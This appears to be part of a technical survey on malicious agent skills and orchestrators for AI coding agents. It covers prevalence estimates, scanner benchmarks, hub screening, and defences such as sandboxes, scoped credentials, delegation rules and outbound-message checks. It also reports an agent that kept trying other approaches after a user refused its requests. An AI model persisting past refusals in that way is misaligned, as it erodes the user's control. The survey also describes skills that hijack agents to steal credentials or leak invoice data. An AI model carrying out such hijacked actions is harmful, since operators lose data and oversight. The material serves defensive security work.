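The estimates differ most between skills flagged as suspicious and skills confirmed as malicious. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a study of skills.rest and SkillsMP, Liu and colleagues found a vulnerability in 26.1% of skills and a pattern that they thought strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2%. A month later, a team that included several of the same researchers ran suspicious skills from the same two hubs in a sandbox, reviewed the results, and confirmed only 0.16% of skills as malicious.

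Many flagged skills are vulnerable but not malicious. The scanner in the first study could not reliably separate attacks from careless code or risky habits. Snyk's scanner flagged 17.7% of ClawHub skills because they fetch outside content, such as web pages or forum posts. These skills expose users to prompt injection, but their authors may have meant no harm.

Snyk found at least one flaw, not necessarily malicious, in 1,467 skills, but the title of its blog post calls them "1467 Malicious Payloads", and Wang and colleagues repeat that description. The confirmed figure of 76 malicious skills is probably too low, because the Snyk researchers did not have time to review everything they had flagged.

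The measured share of malicious skills also depends on when the hub was examined. Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub during a wave of malicious uploads, when it had fewer than 4,000 skills. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng et al., 2026) cites a March statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the hub. That share fits the hub's size in early February. On 9 March ClawHub listed 18,412 skills, so 800 would have been about 4% even if nobody had removed any.

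In ESET's data, the number of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000 between March and May 2026. The number of skills scanned grew much faster, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

The share of skills confirmed as malicious also varies by hub, even when the same people apply the same method. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 entries from ClawHub (0.6%) and 58 among 9,643 from skills.rest (0.6%), but only 7 among 30,789 from skills.sh (0.02%).

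Copies of the same skill raise the counts further. A single ClawHub account published more than 300 malicious skills, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's history, of which only 100 were distinct. Yang and colleagues similarly reduced another collection of 703 to 193. Counting every copy makes sense for an operator browsing a hub, who could come across any of them, but counting distinct skills is better for judging how many different attacks a scanner has to recognise.

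Counts of malicious skills are lower when skills are deleted before researchers collect them. Liu and colleagues' December crawl lost 7,353 skills, 17.3% of the total, because their repositories no longer existed, and malicious skills were probably more common among these than among the rest. The Snyk researchers avoided this problem by using a historical copy of ClawHub that included deleted skills.

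Even the confirmed cases are open to dispute. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills again for intent to harm the user, and classed 95 as malicious, 34 as benign and 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. By that stricter standard, the share of skills that are malicious falls to about 0.1%. Wang and colleagues could still download only 57 of the 157, and the original study's public scanner detected 6 of those. Some malicious behaviour may have depended on servers that no longer existed, but a set this hard to reproduce is a weak basis for an exact figure.

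Broad studies suggest that roughly one to three skills per thousand listings are malicious, outside of mass campaigns. An operator's risk could be higher or lower, because people install some skills far more than others. Snyk found no critical flaws among the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but attackers have faked popularity.

### How scanners examine a skill

Rule-based scanners search a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and runs it. ClawHub's engine works this way and takes about a twentieth of a second per skill. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they cannot determine an action's purpose. One scanner wrongly flagged an ordinary JavaScript function declaration as code that runs text as a program. Services such as VirusTotal also compare files with known malware, which works well when an attacker reuses a program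 that has already been identified.

Other scanners have a language model read the instructions and scripts and judge whether the skill's behaviour fits its stated purpose. For example, a deployment tool needs to open network connections, but a document formatter usually doesn't. In Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, a model gathers information about the project, audits the code, and then reviews its own findings. Another scanner, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that takes a coding agent through a checklist.

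Hybrid scanners combine rules with a model, and the order of the steps affects their errors. In Cisco's skill-scanner, the model can add warnings or raise the severity of those from the rules, but it cannot remove any, so adding it increases false alarms. In NVIDIA's skillspector, a second model pass can discard warnings from the rules, so false alarms may rise or fall.

MalSkills, Wang and colleagues' scanner, also tracks how data moves between files. Their example is a skill for troubleshooting remote access. Its instructions have the agent prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each step could belong to a legitimate tool, so the scanner has to connect them to detect the theft. In a test on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless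 ones. Without the model's final judgement, it flagged 49 harmless skills.

A sandbox runs the skill and records what it does, as Liu and colleagues did before confirming their 157 malicious skills. Harmful behaviour recorded this way is the strongest evidence that a skill is malicious, but a sandbox misses anything the skill doesn't do during the test. A skill whose author has disguised its purpose can still pass, whichever method a hub uses.

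### Accuracy in MalSkillBench

A scanner's *recall* is the share of malicious skills that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

*MalSkillBench* tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Researchers collected 703 of the malicious skills from the wild and took 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214 by adding attacks to copies of legitimate skills. The generated skills covered 108 combinations of what harm the attack did, where it was in the skill, and whether it was in code, instructions or both.

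The researchers then ran each generated skill with a real coding agent in a container. They kept a skill only if system records showed the intended behaviour or a second model judged that the attack had worked. An attack through instructions also counted if the agent recognised it and refused. About 86% of the 3,757 candidates passed. Two reviewers checked a sample of 300 and agreed with every label.

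The table shows how each scanner did on the whole set.

| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and model | 80.5% | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with model) | Rules and model | 71.4% | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 84.6% | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 56.6% | 84.0% | 2,542 |
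| LLM Guard | Model | 59.1% | 44.6% | 1,215 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (rules only) | Rules | 78.5% | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules and models | 93.2% | 28.7% | 82 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (rules only) | Rules | 67.3% | 28.7% | 548 |
| VirusTotal | Many malware engines | 99.5% | 21.6% | 4 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor (rules only) | Rules | 76.2% | 18.6% | 229 |
| SkillScan | Rules | 70.0% | 14.5% | 244 |
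| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 28.5% | 8.7% | 858 |

Scanners with high recall also flagged many harmless skills, and those that rarely raised false alarms missed most attacks. Attacks written purely as instructions were the hardest to catch. AI-Infra-Guard found about 99% of the attacks that involved code, 75% of those that used only instructions, and 36% of the skills that inserted biased or false content into the agent's answers.

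On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9%, and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%. Most of the real skills delivered known kinds of malware through a false prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of them. VirusTotal found 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials in other ways. Only 12 of the 703 were designed to control the agent itself, for example by changing its goals. A scanner can therefore do well against past campaigns and badly against a new kind of attack.

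A company's own tests can also overstate how well its scanner works. Snyk's researchers reported that their critical-level detectors had 90% to 100% recall on the malicious skills they had confirmed, with no false alarms on the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. They cautioned that this result held only for their hand-picked set, and the benchmark suggests they were right.

The benchmark's harmless skills may favour VirusTotal. They were among ClawHub's most downloaded and had already passed the hub's screening, which used VirusTotal, so any skill it had flagged as malicious would probably have been excluded. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data, VirusTotal gave a failing verdict to 36% of the ClawHub skills it had checked. Those verdicts probably include milder "suspicious" ones, but the contrast with 4 in 4,000 shows how much a false alarm rate depends on the sample and on what counts as an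 alarm.

Older security tools don't fill the gaps. Of five scanners for ordinary packages, two found over 97% of the malicious skills but also flagged most of the harmless ones, and the other three found 36% or fewer. Attention Tracker, one of six prompt injection defences tested, flagged every skill in the benchmark, including the harmless ones. Package scanners look for suspicious code and prompt injection tools look for suspicious text, so neither can analyse how a skill's instructions and scripts work together. Combining the two kinds of tool, so that an alert from either one counted, caught nearly all the malicious skills, but the combinations that caught the most also flagged most of the harmless ones.

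### The detectors that hubs use

Yang and colleagues tested the four hub detectors whose code they could study, along with two that no hub used. Their test set had 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. They ran the detectors that use a language model with three models (Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4), so the table gives ranges for those detectors.

| Detector | Hub | Method | Malicious skills blocked | Harmless skills blocked |
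|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | ClawHub | Rules | 7% | 0% |
| skillspector | ClawHub, skillmd.com | Rules only | 52% | 17% |
| skillspector | ClawHub, skillmd.com | Rules and model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | Model | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| skill-scanner | skillmd.com | Rules only | 36% | 12% |
| skill-scanner | skillmd.com | Rules and model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| skillscan-security | None | Rules | 85% | 50% |
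| skill-vetter | None | Model | 92–95% | 6–31% |

The best overall result came from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. ClawHub's own engine blocked no harmless skills but missed more than 90% of the malicious ones. The comparison leaves out the three detectors on skills.sh (Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket) because they run only as remote services.

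Language models helped most with attacks written in plain English. More expensive models didn't reliably do better. A scan cost between $0.0004 and $0.55 per skill. One scan of the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues found on ClawHub would cost about $47,000 at the high end, or about $100 with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6. Some hubs could therefore afford much better screening than simple rules provide.

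The researchers also examined why detectors blocked harmless skills. About 36% of the false findings concerned access to credentials or local files. One detector blocked a phone-call service because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued it, which is how such services normally log in. Other false findings came from poor documentation, insecure code or unrelated uses of words such as "ignore".

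In 64% to 90% of the attacks missed by detectors that use a language model, the detector had found the harmful part but rated its severity too low or dismissed it on review. For example, skill-vetter detected that a skill called project-init installed a startup hook that downloaded and ran unverified code. It recommended removing the hook or checking the code first, but still let the skill through.

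A scanner's verdict can also depend on chance, and a pass on a hub's page reflects only one run. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors three times with the same model and settings. On the set of 157 skills from the earlier study, skillspector gave inconsistent verdicts for 57% and AI-Infra-Guard for 64%. Average accuracy changed much less, so the instability doesn't show up in the usual scores.

When the researchers revised skill-vetter's prompt to address the errors they had found, its overall score improved in eight of nine settings. In one test, GPT-5.4 wrongly blocked about 9 of 150 harmless skills, down from 66, and also missed fewer malicious ones. One of the models still performed poorly on a new benchmark.

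Small models can also work if the scanner gives them less to do. SkillLite, built by Ou and colleagues, uses rules to collect the evidence and a model small enough to run locally to judge it. This lets a company check confidential skills without sending them to an outside provider. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect), was 0.905 on *MalSkillBench* but 0.807 on Liu and colleagues' real skills, a set whose labels Yang and colleagues dispute.

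### Why most alarms are false

Benchmarks contain about as many malicious skills as harmless ones, but on a real hub the harmless ones outnumber the malicious by hundreds to one, so even a good scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills, a better combination than any scanner achieved in the two comparisons above. On a hub of 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' count, it would flag 144 malicious skills and about 2,000 harmless ones.

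1. The hub has 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones.
2. The scanner finds 144 of the malicious skills and misses 16.
3. It also flags 2% of the harmless skills, about 1,997.
4. Of its 2,141 alarms, 144 are right, or about 7%.

In general, if p is the share of malicious skills, r the recall and f the share of harmless skills that the scanner flags, the share of alarms that are right is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

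The same calculation with benchmark results gives an idea of what actual scanners might do on such a hub.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found, of 160 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 157 | About 23,400 | 0.7% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 149 | About 6,300 | 2.3% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 46 | About 2,000 | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | About 100 | 26% |

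An alarm still makes a skill much more likely to be malicious. In the 90% and 2% example, a random skill has a 1 in 625 chance of being malicious, a flagged skill about 1 in 15, and a skill that passes about 1 in 6,100. A scanner is therefore useful for deciding which skills a person should check first, but a poor basis for removing skills automatically. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about nine working weeks to check all 2,141.

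A much smaller share of the same scanner's alarms would be false during a mass attack. If 12% of skills were malicious, roughly as Koi found on ClawHub in February, 86% of its alarms would be correct. If 0.16% were malicious, it could flag no more than about 0.14% of harmless skills for at least half its alarms to be correct.

Keeping false alarms low in a large search is hard but apparently possible. On Wang and colleagues' small test set, MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills, which would mean about 7,500 false alarms among 150,000. In the large search it raised only 220 false alarms, and about 65% of all its alarms were correct. One possible reason for the difference is that the test set's harmless skills were popular ones, which may do more things that look risky than the average skill. The large search cannot show how many malicious skills MalSkills missed, because nobody checked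 the skills it passed.

### Checking flagged skills against their repositories

Holzbauer and colleagues found a similar excess of alarms on real hubs. They gathered 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. Five scanners had each examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and just 33 by all five. If the scanners were mostly detecting real malware, they would probably agree more often.

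The researchers suspected that scanners lacked context, because they usually see a skill without the software project it belongs to. They tested this in four steps:

1. They selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own analysis with GPT-5.3 had rated as risky.
2. They left out ClawHub skills, which have no linked repository, and drew 3,000 cases at random from the rest. They could download the repositories for 2,887.
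3. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and a sample of its code. The researchers combined its assessment with facts such as the project's age, activity and popularity.
4. They counted a case as still suspicious if the repository itself looked suspicious and was not a security tool.

Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained. Two scanners had already flagged these skills, so 0.52% is not an estimate for all skills. About 72% of the flagged skills at least moderately matched their project's subject. A skill that runs commands on a server, for example, is less surprising in a project for managing servers. The check cost about one cent per case.

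The result is strong evidence that most warnings were false, but weaker evidence that the other 2,872 cases were safe. Two researchers checked 20 of the flagged repositories by hand and judged all 18 that were still available to be benign, but that sample is too small to rule out a few malicious ones. The method also counts a coherent project as a sign of safety, and an attacker can copy one. The Paperclip clones looked convincing because the attacker had copied the whole project. The researchers also excluded ClawHub, where Wang and colleagues later found more than half of their confirmed malicious skills.

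### What the hubs do now

ClawHub began scanning every published skill in February 2026, after the first reports of malicious skills. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), the hub calculates a fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, it uploads the files for analysis, which includes a review by a language model. ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily, which can catch a harmful update but not a change on an outside website. OpenClaw's maintainers said the scans were "not a silver bullet".

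By the time of Yang and colleagues' study, ClawHub also displayed reports from skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard. These scanners flag so many skills that users may learn to ignore the reports. skillspector reported at least a minor finding for 91% of skills and advised against installing nearly half.

Other hubs leave more of the checking to the operator. skills.sh shows audits by three security companies but does not require a skill to pass one before listing it. The hub lists a skill automatically when someone installs it with the hub's command-line tool, unless that user has turned off usage reporting. SkillsDirectory checks submissions against more than 50 rules. Neither skills.rest nor SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, runs a scanner, according to Yang and colleagues.

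Scanning hasn't kept malicious skills off the hubs. Wang and colleagues confirmed 262 unreported ones on ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all had some form of screening. They had reported the skills to the hubs but were still waiting for confirmation. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more on ClawHub, including two that delivered infostealers to Macs. These were probably the skills Unit 42 had found. The Paperclip clones on skills.sh and Acronis's count followed later in the year.

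Skill hubs can be slow to remove a skill even after researchers confirm it is malicious. When Snyk published its report on 5 February, 8 of the 76 skills it had confirmed were still available on ClawHub. Two of these inserted hidden characters into the agent's messages and tried to get around its safety rules, but did not steal anything directly, so an operator might have had no reason to complain about either.

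Some hubs also have a weakness that scanning a skill's files cannot fix. skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool download skills directly from GitHub. If a repository's owner changes their account name, somebody else may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills, one with 2,032 downloads, that pointed to seven repositories exposed in this way. They held the abandoned account names so that nobody else could register them, and advised the hubs to distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does.

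## Limiting the damage an installed skill or orchestrator can do

Scanners miss some malicious packages, and pinning only keeps the version an operator approved, which may itself be malicious, so operators should expect to install a bad package sooner or later. How much damage it does depends largely on controls outside the model. A skill's text may persuade a model to look for SSH keys, but the model can't read them if the operating system blocks access to the file.

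### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox for agents should limit the files a program can see, its network access and its environment variables, and withhold credentials unless the operator grants them. Such a sandbox blocks what malicious code tries to do once it is running, such as searching the home directory for keys or planting configuration there.

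Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands is off by default. Commands inside it can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Even there, they cannot change the settings, hooks and MCP server lists that Claude Code loads. They can still read nearly the whole computer, including SSH keys, unless the operator blocks those paths.

Claude Code's documentation describes a weaker sandbox than Anthropic's announcement did. The announcement said that a compromised Claude Code could no longer steal SSH keys or contact an attacker's server. According to the documentation, however, Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks all run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it unless the operator changes a setting, and Claude may retry a failed command outside it. A session with permission prompts switched off can also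 connect to any host unless the operator has set a strict list of allowed hosts.

An orchestrator program starts Claude Code from outside, so the built-in sandbox doesn't restrict it. To restrict it, the operator has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, or start it through Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same kind of limits to a process and everything it launches. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends a virtual machine for the strongest separation. It also warns that any setup that allows outgoing connections can leak what the agent can read. A hook planted in a folder that stays writable can run without a sandbox the next time the operator opens Claude Code normally.

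A tight sandbox also breaks some legitimate skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of document tools that must read and write arbitrary project files, and proposes matching each skill's isolation to the needs it declares. That would require enforced declarations, and most skills today declare nothing.

### Credentials and outbound connections

A stolen credential does less damage if it expires soon and grants little access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes macaroons, which are credentials that a holder can add restrictions to. A subagent's copy might work only for one task, one service address, a few uses, a short time or a named recipient. These restrictions stop a thief from using the credential later for something else, but they don't stop a malicious agent from misusing it during the task. The service that receives the credential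 also has to support the restrictions, and many services don't.

npm shows what happens when a credential can do too much. Attackers with a leaked token that skipped the second login step could create new tokens and add a maintainer to the victim's packages, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). They could then keep their access after the owner cancelled the original token. GitHub now requires a second login step for such changes. From about January 2027 these tokens will also lose the power to publish directly, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains, and a person will have to approve any release they submit. Projects that publish automatically will have to change their release process.

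An operator can also keep the real key away from the agent. Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key on requests to approved hosts. A script that copies the placeholder gets nothing useful. The proxy must decrypt traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. On a Mac, commands cannot read a masked credential file at all, so tools that need the file stop working.

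Limiting outbound connections blocks the upload of stolen data and the download of a second program, which most of the attacks described so far depend on. The limit is usually a list of approved domains. Claude Code's proxy checks the domain but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so malicious code can still upload stolen data to an approved site that accepts uploads from anybody. Some tools, including plain SSH and most database drivers, cannot connect through the proxy, even to an approved host.

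### Permission prompts

A permission prompt can stop any single risky action if the person reads it. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 users, of whom only three said they read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to their files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

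Refusing a request doesn't always stop an agent either. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches until the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

Fewer and better permission prompts may help. Anthropic reports that letting sandboxed commands run without asking cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Skipping those prompts is safe only if the operator has configured the sandbox correctly. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that offers limited permissions, such as sending email only to one company's addresses, and asks again when an agent exceeds them. The tool's users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often.

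### Install scripts and approved packages

Switching off install scripts blocks theft during installation, before any agent or person has used the package. According to GitHub, attackers favor these scripts because they spread malware faster than waiting for somebody to run the package. In npm 12, a developer reviews the blocked scripts, approves the ones the project needs, and commits the list with the code. npm also refuses dependencies fetched from Git or a web address unless the developer allows them, because a Git dependency could run code even with scripts switched off.

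When install scripts are blocked, packages that compile part of their code during installation stop working until somebody approves their scripts. npm has a separate setting for global installations and programs run with `npx`, both common ways to get a command-line tool, so approving scripts for one project doesn't cover them.

An organisation's list of approved packages acts earlier, by preventing installation. Employees then have to wait for reviews and updates, and malicious code that reviewers miss can still get through. The list should name exact versions so that approval doesn't extend to a later malicious release. The organisation also has to enforce the list on its machines. Administrators can make Claude Code use its own sandbox and a fixed set of domains, but Anthropic notes that requiring a container takes device management or software that blocks unapproved programs.

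### What the restrictions cost

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affect coding agents. The study ran 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a command shell, three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the first level, agents had administrator rights and open access. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also limited network access to a fixed list of domains and made the file system read-only outside a small workspace.

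Under the strictest level, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least and its cost rose the most. When a restriction blocked them, agents usually kept working until they ran out of time or submitted a wrong solution.

Davidovich and colleagues give exact success rates at each level for two of the twelve models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. For both, most of the drop came from removing administrator rights. Luna's rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% at that step, then to 53.9% when the researchers added the network and file restrictions. An organisation whose employees already work without administrator rights would therefore probably see a much smaller drop from adding those restrictions.

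Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required a forbidden action. The researchers confirmed that the other 82 were still possible, though 32 needed a new reference solution. Two automatic graders rejected valid answers, so the reported losses are slightly too high. The agents were not told about the restrictions and discovered them when commands failed, so an operator who describes the limits in advance might get better results.

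### Why limits on delegation don't contain an orchestrator

The usual rule for delegation is that a child's permissions must be a subset of its parent's:

P_child ⊆ P_parent

A subagent can then never gain access that the agent above it lacks. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calculates an agent's authority as whatever every member of the chain holds and has not expired:

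P_effective = P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Here P₀ belongs to the person who started the task and Pₙ to the agent about to act. The result can't grow as the chain gets longer, but it can stay the same, so the rule protects the operator only if each step removes something. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends giving a subagent only the tools and data its task requires.

In the invoice example, the rule stops a hijacked reader subagent from giving itself, or any subagent it creates, the ability to send email.

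The same rule hardly restricts the orchestrator. Nothing stands above it except the operator, who gave it the permissions it needs for the work. To pass file access to the reader and email to the mailer, it must hold both:

P_reader ∪ P_mailer ⊆ P_orchestrator

The firm could avoid this by granting the permissions to the subagents directly, but the data would still pass through the orchestrator.

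Other defences have the same gap. *Agent-Native Applications* relies on the orchestrator to check that the permissions fit the task. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) give the same subtask to several agents and select the answer that agrees best with the others. This works against a few bad agents but assumes an honest manager. A credential can remain valid after somebody compromises a member of the chain, so *Agent-ZTA* (2026) checks the chain again before each use and restricts only the affected branches. If the orchestrator is the compromised member, every branch is affected, and someone has to discover the compromise before those branches can be restricted.

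*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests starting from the assumption that a request from a higher-level agent doesn't prove that an action is authorised. A system would then have to check each sensitive action against what the operator asked for, without relying on the orchestrator's account of that request.

### Bounded Agents: banned combinations of actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) puts this check in a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The operator's system declares the task at the start of a session, and the gateway keeps a signed record of what it permits. Muruaga assumes that an attacker may fully control one participant, possibly the orchestrator, but cannot alter the gateway, forge signatures or act across sessions.

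The record lists permitted resources R, action types A and classes of data D, along with banned pairs of actions X. At each delegation the gateway combines the parent's record with the one for the child's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions can only shrink down the chain, and bans accumulate. The gateway also keeps budgets that a child cannot reset, such as one for irreversible actions. Muruaga proves from these rules that no participant in the chain can reach more than the one above it. This again contains a bad subagent but not a bad orchestrator.

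The banned pairs of actions restrict the orchestrator. A typical pair is reading confidential data and sending a message outside the organisation. The gateway keeps one history for the session, so once any agent has read the data, no agent in that session can send a message out, however the orchestrator words the request. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can cause a prohibited outcome. The proof assumes that the list of banned pairs contains at least one pair necessary for each such outcome and that the gateway checks actions one at a time.

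The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. To imitate a fully compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate call in 609 task-and-attack pairs. The table also includes InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 scripted attack cases.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
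| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

Direct harm was harder to stop because it often takes only one action of a permitted type, such as a payment to the wrong person, and the gateway doesn't evaluate the details of a single action. The results also depend heavily on the list of bans being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts on InjecAgent succeeded.

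In 949 AgentDojo combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gateway lowered the completion rate for user tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. Someone has to write three to nine banned pairs for each domain.

The gateway has two limits that matter particularly for orchestrators. It drops a ban on a pair of actions if the declared task explicitly needs both, and many useful tasks involve reading files and then sending email. It also discards the history when a session ends, so an attacker can read files in one session and send them in another. An orchestrator that can open sessions itself could do this easily. Muruaga tested the gateway with 99 scripted delegation chains and 23 self-designed attacks, but not with a live malicious orchestrator directing several agents.

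### RuntimeTickets: checking what each message carries

RuntimeTickets checks the details of a message, so it can protect a task that needs both file access and sending. As explained earlier, its attacker writes the skill but cannot change the operator's task or the checking code. Before the run, a language model reads the task and the skill and proposes a *ticket*, a set of conditions for everything the task sends. The host system accepts the ticket only if it is at least as strict as the operator's existing permissions. A program without a language model then checks each outgoing request, so text in the skill cannot influence the decision. If s is the approved recipient and L the permitted amount, a request e must meet three conditions:

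- recipient(e) = s
- the contents of e pass a validity test for the task's deliverable
- amount already sent + amount(e) ≤ L

The program blocks requests that fail a condition and holds back any request whose contents it cannot read. In one test case, a skill told the agent to send system information to the same address as the finished document. The agent tried to send the system information first, but it was encrypted, so the program held the request back. It then allowed the request containing the document.

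Gao and colleagues built 60 pairs of skills from published datasets, each pair containing a malicious and a harmless version. They kept a pair for the main comparison only if its attack involved sending something out and an agent had attempted that attack in a trial run. They ran these pairs on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent with the models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

| Defence | Attempted attacks that got through | All attack runs that got through | Harmless runs blocked |
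|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Fixed list of approved recipients | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed list did badly partly because the researchers deliberately let some attacks use a destination already on the list. This is a realistic worst case for a firm whose agents use common services. Agents completed about as many harmless deliveries with tickets (68.4%) as without any defence (66.7%).

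The samples were small. The published percentages are consistent with a comparison of only 11 pairs, and the 75% figure appears to represent six of eight attacks. The tasks were simple, with a single deliverable sent unencrypted to a known recipient. RuntimeTickets checks only outgoing data, so it would not stop a skill from deleting files.

The same check could apply to an orchestrator running inside the agent container, because the program controls the container's only route to the network, but Gao and colleagues did not test this. The operator's own system would have to specify the recipients, since a malicious orchestrator that described the task could name its publisher as one.

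### The invoice orchestrator with these controls

In the earlier example, a malicious orchestrator had the reader prepare a list of suppliers and bank details, then had the mailer send it to a supposed accountant. The table shows how each control would affect that plan.

| Control | What it stops | What still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Install scripts off | Theft while npm installs dependencies | Everything after the firm starts the orchestrator |
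| Container around the whole program | Access to files outside the invoice folder; planted configuration on the host | Reading invoices and sending email |
| List of approved domains | Upload to the publisher's server | Sending the table through the firm's own mail service |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | Use of the mailbox after the task ends | Sending the table during the task, unless the credential also limits recipients |
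| Prompt before each email | The leak, if the clerk notices the address | The leak, if the clerk clicks through |
| Subset rule for delegation | A leak by a hijacked reader alone | The orchestrator's leak |
| Ban on reading files and then emailing outsiders | The leak, along with the supplier confirmations | The leak, if the firm lifts the ban so that confirmations work |
| Check of each email's recipient, contents and number | The email to the false accountant | Any harm that fits in an approved email |

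The last control would protect the firm most. The firm's mail server could accept messages from the orchestrator only if they go to an address in the supplier register, follow the confirmation template and are limited to one per invoice. This check belongs on the mail server because the messages are readable there. The orchestrator must not be able to edit the register. Without such a check, the firm would have to either accept the risk of a leak or ban the combination of actions and lose its confirmations.

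The orchestrator could still read every invoice in its folder, confirm a false amount to a real supplier, and report to the clerk that nothing was wrong. If the publisher were a registered supplier, a message to its address would pass the recipient check. Preventing the false payment described earlier requires a similar check of the account number, at the bank or in the accounting system.

### Logs of what subagents did

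An orchestrator's final report is the least useful record of an attack, because a malicious publisher controls it. The operator needs records of four things:

- **The delegation:** who started each subagent, with the full text of its task, its model, its tools and its permission mode.
- **The actions:** each tool call with its inputs and result, and who or what approved it.
- **The handovers:** what each subagent reported, and what the orchestrator passed on to the next one.
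- **The effects on the machine:** programs started, files changed and outside addresses contacted.

A record of the handovers would reveal the invoice leak. The reader's log shows an ordinary table and the mailer's log shows an ordinary email, and only the record of the orchestrator copying the table into the email connects them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that tools may see a credential that identifies the program but not the user behind the request. A shared task number in every log entry would let an investigator trace the task from one log to the next.

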